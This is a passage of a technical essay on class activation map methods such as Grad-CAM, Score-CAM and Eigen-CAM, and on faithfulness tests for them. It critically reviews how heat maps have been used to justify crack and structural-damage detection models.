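$$L_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The map's average is therefore the class score. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) treats this kind of conservation as a requirement for CAM-family maps, but most of CAM's successors lack it.

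Networks with a different ending need rebuilding and retraining before CAM will work, and the map then explains the rebuilt network. In a comparison by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the rebuilt version of VGG-16, a common convolutional network, misclassified 33.4% of everyday photographs, against 30.4% for the original. Their own method avoids the rebuilding by taking the weights from gradients:

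1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over each map to get that map's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
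4. Replace negative values with zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values for display, usually to run from 0 to 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its features are the most specific to particular objects, and they retain the spatial information that the fully connected layers lose. If the network ends in global average pooling, the Grad-CAM weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor, which the rescaling removes.

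### A 2×2 example

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to thin, irregular dark lines and the second to the straight joints between concrete panels:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for "cracked" are 0.5 and −0.25, so joints count against a crack. The weighted sum, before and after step 4, is

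$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For simplicity, this example treats the class score as the sum of the four cells before step 4, which is 1.0. The crack cell added 2.0 to the score, and the two joint cells together subtracted 1.0. In the finished map, the joint cells have the same value as the bottom-right cell, where neither feature was present.

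If the joints were twice as strong, the score would fall to zero, and if they were three times as strong, it would be −1.0. The finished map would be identical in all three cases, so an inspector couldn't tell from the red patch whether the network had given the crack a fairly high score or a negative one.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a crack classifier's other class is "intact", and an inspector checking a doubtful crack would want to see the evidence for "intact". The same paper suggests reversing the sign of the gradients to make a second map, which here has 0.5 in each joint cell and zero elsewhere. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, suggests that the map before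 step 4 should count as the original explanation.

The choice of class score matters too. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before softmax, the step that converts scores into probabilities, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, came across software that uses the probability. Cai derives how the two maps are related. For a classifier with two classes, where *p* is the probability of "cracked", the formula reduces to

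$$L_{\text{probability}} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(L_{\text{cracked}} - L_{\text{intact}}\big)$$

before negative values are dropped. A shadow that raises both scores equally would appear in a map made from the "cracked" score and cancel out of one made from the probability. Studies should state which one they used.

### Averaging and its alternatives

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, its average gradient, even if the gradient differs from cell to cell. For example, a 2×2 feature map might have the value 3 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, with a gradient of 1 in the top-left cell and zero elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 0.75, even though small changes in the bottom-right cell have no effect on the score.

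HiResCAM, introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead:

$$L = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, which gives 3 in the top-left cell and 0 in the bottom-right. The difference can matter in practice. According to *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Grad-CAM placed the evidence for a collapsed lung on the heart, and HiResCAM placed it on the lung. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found positive scores in a part of the image that their network could not use.

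This problem does not arise when global average pooling follows the chosen layer, because all cells of a feature map then have the same gradient and averaging changes nothing. Cai shows that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map in this case. A standard ResNet has global average pooling after its last convolutional layer, but VGG does not.

**Grad-CAM++** keeps one weight per feature map but computes it from positive gradients only, with a coefficient *a* for each cell:

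$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM++ to stop small features from fading. In their example, three feature maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, and the gradient is 1 in the active cells and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights the maps 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest dominates. Grad-CAM++ uses coefficients that are meant to even out these weights, which would help if a patch contains one long crack and one short one. In a network with global average pooling, however, the gradient is the same in active and inactive cells, so this problem doesn't arise.

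Lerma and Lucas doubt that the coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have much effect. They computed them for 10,000 everyday photographs and found nearly all of them close to 0.5, apart from a few unstable values as extreme as −1.4 million. If the coefficients are constant, Grad-CAM++ is equivalent to Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. They also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps.

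Grad-CAM++ removes negative gradients early, which discards more evidence than step 4 of Grad-CAM does. Suppose the joint feature in the 2×2 example also had the value 4 in the crack's cell. Grad-CAM would subtract 1 from that cell, leaving 1. Grad-CAM++ would give the joint feature a weight of zero, so the cell would keep its full value.

**Score-CAM** does without gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the photograph by it. Only the regions where that feature is active stay visible. They run the network on each masked photograph, and the resulting class score, less the score of a baseline image, determines the weight:

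$$S_k = f\big(x \odot s(\mathrm{Up}(A^k))\big) - f(x_b),\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_m e^{S_m}}$$

Here *f* is the class score, Up enlarges the feature map, *s* rescales it and *x_b* is the baseline image. The exponentials make every weight positive, so a feature that lowers the class score can only get a small positive weight. If the masked photographs in the 2×2 example scored 2.0 and −1.0, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05. The two joint cells would then get about 0.1 each, and the heat map would show them as weak evidence for a crack.

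Masking also has the same problem as black baselines, because multiplying raw pixel values by zero turns the hidden part of a wall black. Score-CAM is also slow, because it runs the network once for every feature map. Cai reports that processing 50,000 photographs with a 50-layer ResNet took over 32 hours with Score-CAM and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM.

Another way to deal with unreliable gradients is to average them along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) does this starting from a black image, which has the same drawback for dark cracks.

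### Does Eigen-CAM explain a decision?

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor the class score. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the feature maps as a table *A* with one row per cell and one column per feature map. They then find the first principal component *v*₁, the mix of features that accounts for most of the activity in the table, and calculate how strongly each cell expresses it:

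$$L = A\,v_1$$

In the 2×2 example, the crack feature has the larger sum of squares (16 against 8), so the first component consists entirely of that feature. The map is 4 in the top-left cell and zero elsewhere, which matches Grad-CAM's map after rescaling. If the joint values were 3 instead of 2, their sum of squares would be 18, so the first component would switch to the joint feature and Eigen-CAM would highlight the two joint cells. The class score would still favour "cracked", at 0.5, but the map would show only the evidence against it.

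The Eigen-CAM map would also be the same if someone asked why the patch was "intact". Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this as an advantage. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the network changed its answer, and the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical while the Grad-CAM maps changed. That stability is useful for finding objects, but a map that explains the network's decision should change when the decision changes.

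Eigen-CAM summarizes what the chosen layer responds to most strongly. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that the method does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. It can still help diagnose errors. If a network misses a crack that Eigen-CAM highlights, the convolutional layers probably registered the crack, and the fault may lie in the layers that turn features into a class.

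### How large one cell is

Many convolutional networks halve the width of the image five times, a 32-fold reduction, so a photograph 224 pixels wide ends up 7 cells wide. If each pixel covers 0.43 mm of concrete, each cell covers about 14 mm. A crack two pixels (0.86 mm) wide that runs straight across a cell fills one sixteenth of it.

The map therefore can't show how wide the crack is. Even the 3 mm limit for columns on the Italian inspection form is far smaller than a cell. In SDNET2018, a patch is about 60 mm wide, so each cell of a 7×7 map is nearly 9 mm wide, and the finest cracks fill less than a hundredth of each cell they cross.

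None of this is obvious from the finished picture, because software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cell values, with nearer cells counting more. This turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixels without adding information. A single high cell surrounded by zeros becomes a smooth blob 64 pixels across (about 28 mm), 32 times the width of the crack. The blob's colour fades away from the centre because of the interpolation, not because the network relied less on the outer pixels.

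The evidence may lie outside the highlighted cell. Every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so a cell in the last layer depends on a region of the photograph much larger than its own 32 by 32 pixels.

Coarse cells also limit how well a map can match a crack mask. Imagine a perfect map that marks every cell a straight, vertical two-pixel crack passes through and no others, with no interpolation. It finds the whole crack, but most of what it marks is intact:

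| Reduction | Map size | Width of one cell | Share of cell filled by crack | F1 score of the perfect map |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32-fold | 7×7 | 13.8 mm | 6% | 12% |
| 16-fold | 14×14 | 6.9 mm | 12.5% | 22% |
| 8-fold | 28×28 | 3.4 mm | 25% | 40% |
| 4-fold | 56×56 | 1.7 mm | 50% | 67% |

A low F1 score for Grad-CAM on thin cracks therefore does not prove that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Checking only whether the map's highest point falls near the crack is a fairer test for coarse maps, but it is also easier to pass.

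An obvious response is to take the map from an earlier layer, where the cells are smaller. But earlier features are less specific. A filter for dark edges responds to cracks, joints and shadows alike, and a single weight for its feature map highlights all of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, therefore weight each cell by its own gradient, if that is positive:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k}\Big) \odot A^k\Big)$$

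Some methods combine class activation maps from several layers, taking the rough location from the deep layers and the detail from the shallow ones. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) notes that shallow layers hold finer but noisier information, but argues that one weight per feature map can still work in those layers if the noise is reduced.

Guided Grad-CAM, developed by Selvaraju and colleagues, adds detail differently. It multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient. The product can trace a crack sharply, but the sharp lines come entirely from the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this map is nearly identical for different classes, so only the coarse map links the picture to the class "cracked".

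### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network has no single class score to differentiate, because it computes one for every pixel. Seg-Grad-CAM, from *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020), adds up the scores over a chosen set of output pixels *M*,

$$S_M = \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y_{ij}$$

where *yᵢⱼ* is the score for "crack" at pixel (*i*, *j*). The remaining steps are those of Grad-CAM. The set can be one pixel, one crack or the whole image, and each choice asks a different question. A straight two-pixel crack across a 224-pixel image occupies under 1% of it, so a sum over the whole image may mostly reflect the intact wall. To find out why the network marked a particular crack, it makes more sense to use only the pixels it marked.

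Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, use the average over the whole output as the score, because it retains the most information. Their network locates the tips of fatigue cracks in metal from measurements of how each point of the surface moves under load, not from ordinary photographs. The last layers gave uninformative maps, so the researchers averaged maps from the earlier, contracting part of the network. Maps from different methods differed much more than they usually do for classifiers, and even with one method the map changed with the layer and score chosen. Talies and colleagues suspect skip connections are part of the reason.

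Gradient-free methods need a substitute score as well. Talies and colleagues suggest measuring how much the summed scores, or the overlap between predicted and reference masks, drop. *Automatic Classification and Segmentation of Tunnel Cracks Based on Deep Learning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Score-CAM to a network that outlines cracks in tunnel linings, but does not state how the network's output was reduced to one number. It shows heat maps from successive layers for a single photograph. An early map highlights the crack, the lining and the lighting, and the later ones narrow to the crack.

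The maps from the last layers of a segmentation network have to resemble the outline of the crack, because the network computes the outline from those layers. Feng and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign of how the network reaches its decision, but the map from the early layer is more informative, since it raises the possibility that the lighting affects the result. They did not test this possibility, for instance by changing the lighting and checking whether the outline moved.

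### Vision transformers

All these methods rely on each cell in the feature map describing the part of the photograph at the same position. This is roughly true of convolutional networks, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood. A vision transformer's tiles also form a grid, so software can arrange their numbers like feature maps. But self-attention combines information from different tiles, so by the last layer the numbers for a tile of plain concrete may describe a crack on the other side of the image.

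Many vision transformers also predict the class from an extra "class token", a list of numbers that gathers information from all the tiles. The final values of the tiles then have no effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed from them is blank. The user has to choose an earlier layer. Transformer features can also be negative, unlike those that have passed through a ReLU. A negative feature with a negative weight gives a positive attribution, which makes it harder to interpret a highlighted cell as the presence of a feature.

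Samsami and Nassar found that Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM maps were much worse on a small vision transformer than on convolutional networks trained on the same bridge decks. Other transformers may suit these methods better. The Swin Transformer restricts attention to small windows and averages over all positions at the end, so its cells are probably more closely tied to their places in the photograph. Cai applied the gradient-based methods to this model.

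## What heat maps have been said to reveal about learned features

Most researchers who apply these methods to photographs of damage conclude that the network has learned to recognise damage, because the heat maps highlight it. This conclusion is welcome because, as Samsami and Nassar note, transportation agencies hesitate to adopt models whose decisions nobody can examine.

Bukhsh, Jansen and Saeed (2021), in *Damage detection using in-domain and cross-domain transfer learning*, gave an early and unusually explicit version of the argument. They trained networks on six public sets of bridge-inspection photographs and made Grad-CAM maps for VGG16, which had performed well on most of them. In their view, maps that accompany correct answers validate that the model uses the right areas. Since the maps also reveal the logic of such models, "decision-makers and infrastructure managers can trust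 them for automatic damage detection tasks". Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The heat lies on the crack.
2. So the model used the crack.
3. So it will use cracks in photographs taken elsewhere.
4. So engineers can trust it.

Later studies make the same argument about other methods and kinds of damage, sometimes more strongly. In *Physical interpretation of machine learning-based recognition of defects*, Cardellicchio, Ruggieri and colleagues (2023) report that class activation maps highlight defects on concrete bridges "nearly perfectly". They scored the maps by eye and added two numerical indexes of their own. In *Interpretation and understanding of asphalt crack detection deep learning models*, Ruwanpathirana, Thilakarathna and Baduge (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to road surfaces and concluded that their network used the pixels inside cracks to classify images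 as cracked. *A post-hoc analysis of a deep learning approach for crack identification* combines decision trees with LRP-based maps and says the analysis will give the domain expert confidence.

Ma and Chen (2025) make the strongest claim, saying in *STPEIC* that Grad-CAM maps confirm that their system learned meaningful features and does not rely on spurious correlations. They trained one Swin Transformer to name the structural component in a post-earthquake photograph and another to grade its damage, and both were about 85% accurate.

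Two further studies describe their maps in more detail. In *Interpretability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Crack Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) compared five variants of VGG. In *Explainable Ensemble Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Post-Disaster Structural Damage Assessment*, Sezgin, Açıkgenç Ulaş and colleagues (2026) trained six convolutional networks on ground photographs of the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquakes in Turkey. An ensemble of the six, which averages their probabilities and gives the better networks more weight, was 93.8% accurate across 15 classes.

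| Study | Photographs | Maps | How the researchers judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukhsh and colleagues | Six bridge-inspection sets | One figure with examples from all six | By eye |
| Wu and colleagues | Crack photographs, 687 in the test set | 50 cracked photographs, a few of them printed | By eye |
| Ma and Chen | One post-earthquake set | Eight printed, four for each model | By eye |
| Sezgin and colleagues | 13,270 from the 2023 earthquakes | One photograph printed with six maps; measurements on correctly classified test photographs | By eye, and by the share of heat inside marked boxes |

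### Is the heat on the damage?

Sezgin and colleagues conclude from the one photograph they print that all six networks concentrate on relevant areas and not on the background. Their test set contains 1,327 photographs, so a method that found the damage only once in a hundred times would still give them about 13 good pictures to choose from. Nothing suggests that they searched for a flattering example, but a reader can't tell how typical this one is.

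Choosing examples at random would solve this problem only if the sample were large enough. Ma and Chen do not say how they chose theirs, but suppose they chose at random and all four maps for each model were good. By the usual 95% standard, a model's maps could still miss the relevant region in just over half of all photographs. Wu and colleagues examined 50 maps. If 50 randomly chosen maps were all good, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 6%.

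Researchers also tend to select maps from cases the model got right. Sezgin and colleagues measured heat only on correctly classified photographs, and Bukhsh and colleagues tie their validation to correct answers. Yet one of the most informative maps Bukhsh and colleagues print comes from an error, in which VGG16 classified healthy concrete as cracked and the heat lay on its rough texture. If the map is faithful, similar texture could cause false alarms on other bridges. Bukhsh and colleagues also tried several layers of the network before printing their maps, and each additional layer is another chance to find a convincing picture.

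Even a representative sample of good maps could have a trivial explanation. People who photograph damage usually put it near the middle of the frame, so a map that highlights the middle will often highlight the damage. Wu and colleagues write that one network's main focus was "no longer the center of the image, but the entire crack", which suggests that the maps for the networks they had examined before it were hottest in the centre. A fair test would compare each map with a central blob that is the same for every photograph.

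Ma and Chen count heat on clean, undamaged surfaces as correct for the class "undamaged". Almost any map with heat somewhere on the component would count as correct by that standard, so it's hard to say what a bad map would look like for an intact structure.

Sezgin and colleagues did go beyond visual judgement. They calculated how much of each map's heat fell inside the boxes that annotators had drawn:

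$$\mathrm{ALR} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in B} H(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in I} H(x,y)}$$

Here *H* is the heat at each pixel, *B* the marked region and *I* the whole image. This "attention localization ratio" averaged 0.74 for the ensemble and 0.66 for the best single network.

Whether 0.74 is good depends on the size of the boxes, which the study does not report. A map with equal heat everywhere scores the share of the photograph that the boxes cover, so an uninformative map would score 0.70 if the boxes covered 70%. The ratio was higher for collapsed buildings and severe wall damage than for minor and moderate wall damage. Sezgin and colleagues attribute this to how distinctive the damage looks, but a collapsed building probably also fills more of the frame than a minor crack does. A third of the marked regions in the dataset show undamaged components, and it is unclear whether the ratio includes them.

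The comparison between 0.74 and 0.66 is also hard to interpret. The ensemble has no last convolutional layer of its own, so its Grad-CAM map has to be made by combining the maps from its six networks, and the study does not explain how they were combined. If they were averaged, the combined map for any one photograph could not have a larger share of its heat inside the box than the best of the six maps. The improvement may then come partly from the choice of single network for the comparison.

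### Did the model use what the heat covers?

Even when a heat map highlights the damage, the method that produced it may be the cause, for example through the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Ruwanpathirana and colleagues found that the attribution lies inside asphalt cracks, but how much this reveals about the network depends on the baseline they used. With a white baseline, some concentration on dark cracks would be expected even from a network that responded equally to every pixel.

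A highlighted region can also contain several features. When Ma and Chen's component model classifies a flat, cracked panel as a wall, the heat map highlights the panel, cracks included. Only the flat surface is a good reason for that classification. The coarse map would look equally convincing if the cracks raised the score for "wall", a shortcut that would fail on intact walls.

Ma and Chen do not make clear what the maps in their study measure. They first describe ordinary Grad-CAM, with gradients taken at an attention layer whose outputs they rearrange into a grid, but then write that they used the attention weights from the final layers. These weights are the same whichever class a user asks about. The two procedures can highlight different regions, so a reader repeating the analysis would have to guess which one they used.

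Conversely, a map can fail to highlight a feature that the model uses. Wu and colleagues tested a network they call VGG4, which is VGG16 with one block of convolutional layers removed. It classified all 687 test photographs correctly. Grad-CAM gave no usable location for one photograph because the gradients had vanished, while Score-CAM highlighted the crack in the same photograph. Wu and colleagues reasonably blame Grad-CAM for the blank map, but they then accept the Score-CAM map because it shows what they hoped to find. If researchers keep only the maps that highlight the crack, those maps cannot count as evidence that the network uses cracks.

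One way to check a heat map is to change the crack in the photograph and see whether the model's answer changes, as the deletion tests described earlier do automatically. Another is to compare the heat map with an independent prediction of what the model ought to use.

### When physics makes the prediction

In studies of vibration signals, engineers can predict roughly which parts of the signal should matter before they compute a map, because damage usually makes a structure less stiff and so changes the frequencies at which it vibrates. Silva (2022), in *Explainable convolutional neural networks for Structural Health Monitoring based on transmissibility functions*, simulated an aluminium beam and reduced its stiffness in places. The network's inputs were transmissibility functions, each of which is the ratio between the vibration spectra at two points of the structure. Layer-wise relevance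 propagation (LRP) gave each input a relevance score, and most of the highest-scoring inputs were ones that earlier research had found sensitive to damage. Parziale, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of convolutional neural networks for damage diagnosis using transmissibility functions*, added a large steel frame in the laboratory, where loosened bolts served as damage. They again found close agreement with the literature and compared LRP with other explanation methods. This agreement is stronger evidence than a good-looking overlay on a photograph, particularly for the simulated beam, where the researchers set the damage themselves and no lighting or camera effects could mislead the network. The remaining high-scoring inputs could be either signs of damage that earlier research had missed or shortcuts.

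Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the evolution of dynamic characteristics and seismic damage*, simulated a precast concrete frame designed to return to its original position after an earthquake. They used Grad-CAM and a gradient-based SHAP method to interpret a network that predicted the frame's damage, and found that the network tended to rely on the lower frequencies. They consider this consistent with human experience, and it also fits their simulations, in which the frame's natural frequency fell as the shaking grew stronger, a sign of lost stiffness. Another possible explanation is that the network estimated the strength of the earthquake instead of detecting the loss of stiffness, since stronger shaking probably also produces larger slow movements. Stiffness fell as shaking increased in the simulations, but real buildings of different quality could lose different amounts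 of stiffness in the same earthquake. Filtering out the lower frequencies would show whether the network needs them, but not whether it uses them to estimate the strength of the shaking or the loss of stiffness.

### Will it work on other structures?

A heat map describes one prediction on one photograph. Researchers who conclude from it that the model will use cracks in other photographs have to assume that nothing else in those photographs will influence the model more. Ma and Chen's claim to have ruled out spurious correlations is weakest on this point because they used a single dataset, and its test photographs may share any misleading cue in the training photographs. They acknowledge that building styles and materials in other regions could affect the model's performance.

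Sezgin and colleagues held back some groups of photographs, which they describe as unseen disaster events. On these, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 87.6%, so its error rate doubled from about 6% to 12%. On unseen types of construction, it was 89.1% accurate. They consider this reasonable transferability, and it may be, but the heat maps did not indicate how large the drop would be. It is also unclear how much the held-back photographs differed from the rest, since the study describes the whole dataset as coming from the earthquakes of 6 February 2023.

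The experiments by Bukhsh and colleagues are another reason to be cautious about treating "the crack" as a single feature that a network learns once and then recognises everywhere. On a small set of bridge photographs from Cambridge, a network trained from scratch scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks first trained on one of the other five inspection sets scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On deck patches from SDNET2018, the network trained from scratch scored 0.74, and networks first trained on another set scored between 0.72 and 0.81. What a network learns from one collection of damaged concrete thus helps on some other collections and not on others. The experiments did not test a finished crack detector on a new bridge.

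In *Towards reliable deep learning for post-disaster damage Assessment*, Lagap, Ghaffarian and colleagues (2025) used xBD satellite images from three American tornadoes, in Joplin, Moore and Tuscaloosa. They added several kinds of attention module to eight network designs, compared 32 configurations, and used Grad-CAM and saliency maps to visualise how the models made predictions. They concluded that multihead attention, the kind used in transformers, gave the highest reliability and a better focus on severe damage.

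A tornado destroys houses in a strip, so a destroyed house usually has debris and other destroyed houses around it. Heat centred on the house would look right even if the network would grade the same house differently without those surroundings. Guo and colleagues found this kind of dependence on neighbours in models trained on xBD, but they found it when they moved buildings in the images, not by inspecting heat maps. Multihead attention could make the maps even harder to interpret, because heat on one house may then partly reflect the houses around it.

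### The right region and the wrong answer

Even a model that relies on the damage, and will continue to do so elsewhere, can misjudge how severe it is. In the classification that Sezgin and colleagues use, a "Type-C" column has lost its concrete cover, but its reinforcing bars have not buckled. In a "Type-D" column, the bars have buckled or the core has crumbled, and the column has lost much of its load-bearing capacity. A Grad-CAM map of either column would ideally highlight the broken area. If the model misclassified a Type-D column as Type-C, the map would probably still look right, and an engineer reassured by it could underestimate the danger.

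Models often confuse neighbouring grades of damage. Sezgin and colleagues found that many of the ensemble's mistakes were of this kind, and Ma and Chen's damage model sometimes confused minor with moderate damage. In both cases, the heat map can highlight real cracks even when the model assigns the wrong grade.

In one study of sewers, the heat maps highlighted a sensible part of the image, but the network's grades were often wrong. Gutiérrez-Mondragón, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2020), in *Obstruction level detection of sewer videos using convolutional neural networks*, trained a small network to grade how dirty a pipe was on a four-level scale, using frames from inspection videos recorded in the Barcelona area. LRP placed the main evidence for obstruction along the floor of the pipe, where sediment collects. Yet the network chose the correct level for only 53.7% of the frames, compared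 with about 25% for guessing. Another 34.7% were one level off. Some of these errors may come from inconsistent labels, because the operators who labelled the videos applied different standards.

Sezgin and colleagues have a more direct tool than the heat map for deciding which answers to check. They ran the ensemble 30 times on each photograph, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and measured how much the answers varied. The average uncertainty score was 0.031 for correct answers and 0.118 for wrong ones. They could not make the same comparison for the heat maps because they measured the heat only for correct answers.

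### Maps as a source of suspicions

Defenders of heat maps can accept all of this and reply that the maps are still useful because they can expose a model's reliance on bad cues. A single map that highlights a watermark is enough to make developers investigate, even though a hundred maps that highlight cracks can't prove that the model is sound. This seems right to me in principle, and the sewer study shows what this use of heat maps can achieve in practice.

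The LRP maps for clean pipes concentrated on circles. Some were features of the pipe that recur along its length, and one was an artificial guidance circle that helps the operator centre the camera. Gutiérrez-Mondragón and colleagues defend circles as a cue because a large obstruction would hide them or change the light so much that they disappeared. They also admit that they can't tell whether the network would do better without the guidance circle. Painting it out of the test frames would at least show how much the network depends on it. If the network relies heavily on the circle, it may be less likely to recognise clean pipes filmed with equipment that doesn't have one.

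The same maps linked abrupt changes in illumination to obstruction. Light spreads smoothly through a clean pipe but forms patches of strong contrast in an obstructed one, so the cue makes sense under normal conditions. It could also explain why the network struggles with rain and unusual camera angles, which change the light in the picture without any obstruction. Gutiérrez-Mondragón and colleagues recommended that operators position the camera more carefully and avoid filming in heavy rain. This advice is useful even if the maps are only roughly faithful, because the failures in rain are visible in the predictions.

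VGG3, the smallest of Wu and colleagues' networks, classified every test photograph correctly, but its heat maps highlighted the concrete around the crack. They concluded that it had learned the features of intact concrete, not those of cracks, and that using it in practice would be a serious safety hazard. To correct this, they trained it first on 236 cracked and 204 intact patches with similar backgrounds, and then on the larger dataset. The new maps roughly followed the edges of the crack, although some heat may have remained on the background.

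The repair is less convincing than the discovery, because Wu and colleagues judged it mainly by the maps that had prompted it. The retrained network missed 1.2% of cracked photographs, whereas the original had missed none in the test set. That could be acceptable if the new network worked better on unfamiliar surfaces, but they don't report testing this.

Another experiment in the study casts some doubt on the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues thinned a crack step by step and filled the gap with background pixels, producing 23 images in which the crack covered as little as 0.32% of the picture. VGG3 classified the image as intact when the crack covered 0.32% and as cracked at 0.42%. The other four networks classified every image as cracked. Since every image still contained some crack, a network that relied entirely on the background could have done the same. VGG3 is therefore the only one of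 the five whose output was shown to change with the crack.

It is unclear whether this was the original VGG3 or the retrained one. If it was the original, the network may have worked by measuring how much of the picture looked like intact concrete. Heat on the background would then fairly reflect its method, which would still depend on cracks but would tend to miss the smallest ones. A suspicious map is a reason to run an experiment like this one before retraining, with a crack-free version of each image included.

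Some misleading cues never appear as a suspicious spot on a heat map because they affect the whole image. For example, the photographs of cracks in a collection may be slightly darker overall, or come from a camera with a different colour balance. Attributing the model's predictions to named measurements can help in these cases. *Earthquake Induced Building Damage Mapping Using Explainable AI (XAI)* applies SHAP to a model whose inputs are descriptors calculated from the image, not raw pixels. Researchers can then see that an irrelevant descriptor has a large influence, remove it, and retrain the model.

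## Whether the maps are faithful to the model

A faithful map may highlight something other than damage, as with the classifier that relied on shadows. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the pixels that a map highlights and measuring how the model's output changes, rather than by comparing the map with marked damage.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two automatic tests. **Deletion** starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels with a neutral fill, beginning with those the map ranks highest. **Insertion** starts from an image that consists only of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. After each step, the network computes the probability of the class again. With a faithful map, the probability should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. The area under each curve summarises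 the result. For *N* equal steps with probabilities *p*₀ to *p_N*, it is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a cracked patch the following probabilities of "cracked":

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletion | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

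The deletion area is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.3125, where lower is better. The insertion area is (0.05 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.7875, where higher is better. The insertion area minus the deletion area is 0.475.

If both tests use the same fill, a random order of pixels would have an average gap of zero. Reversing a map, so that its coldest pixels come first, swaps the two areas, because deleting the coldest pixels first produces the same images as inserting the hottest first, in the opposite sequence. Reversing the map in this example would give a gap of −0.475. A clearly negative gap therefore means that the map would rank the pixels better if its order were reversed.

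The areas also depend on how confident the model is. If a crack is so obvious that the probability stays near 1 until most of the crack has been removed, every map gets a high deletion area. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest on the same model and photographs.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right. Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, tests the sizes too. It subtracts a random perturbation *I* from the image *x*, uses the map *φ* to predict how much the class score *S* will change, and squares the error:

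$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [S(x) - S(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. The three-pixel crack from the discussion of gradients shows how much depends on the choice of perturbation. Its score is 1.0. Brightening the crack by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, and filling it to match the wall, which takes 0.8, lowers the score by 1.0. The squared errors of four maps are:

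| Map | Crack slightly brighter | Crack filled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average gradient between intact wall and photograph (0.625, −1.25, 0.625) | 0.006 | 0 |
| Gradient without signs (1, 2, 1) | 0.16 | 6.76 |
| Blank map (0, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The gradient is perfectly faithful for the small change, as the average gradient is for the large one. More generally, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some kind of perturbation. The evaluator's choice of perturbation may therefore determine which method scores best.

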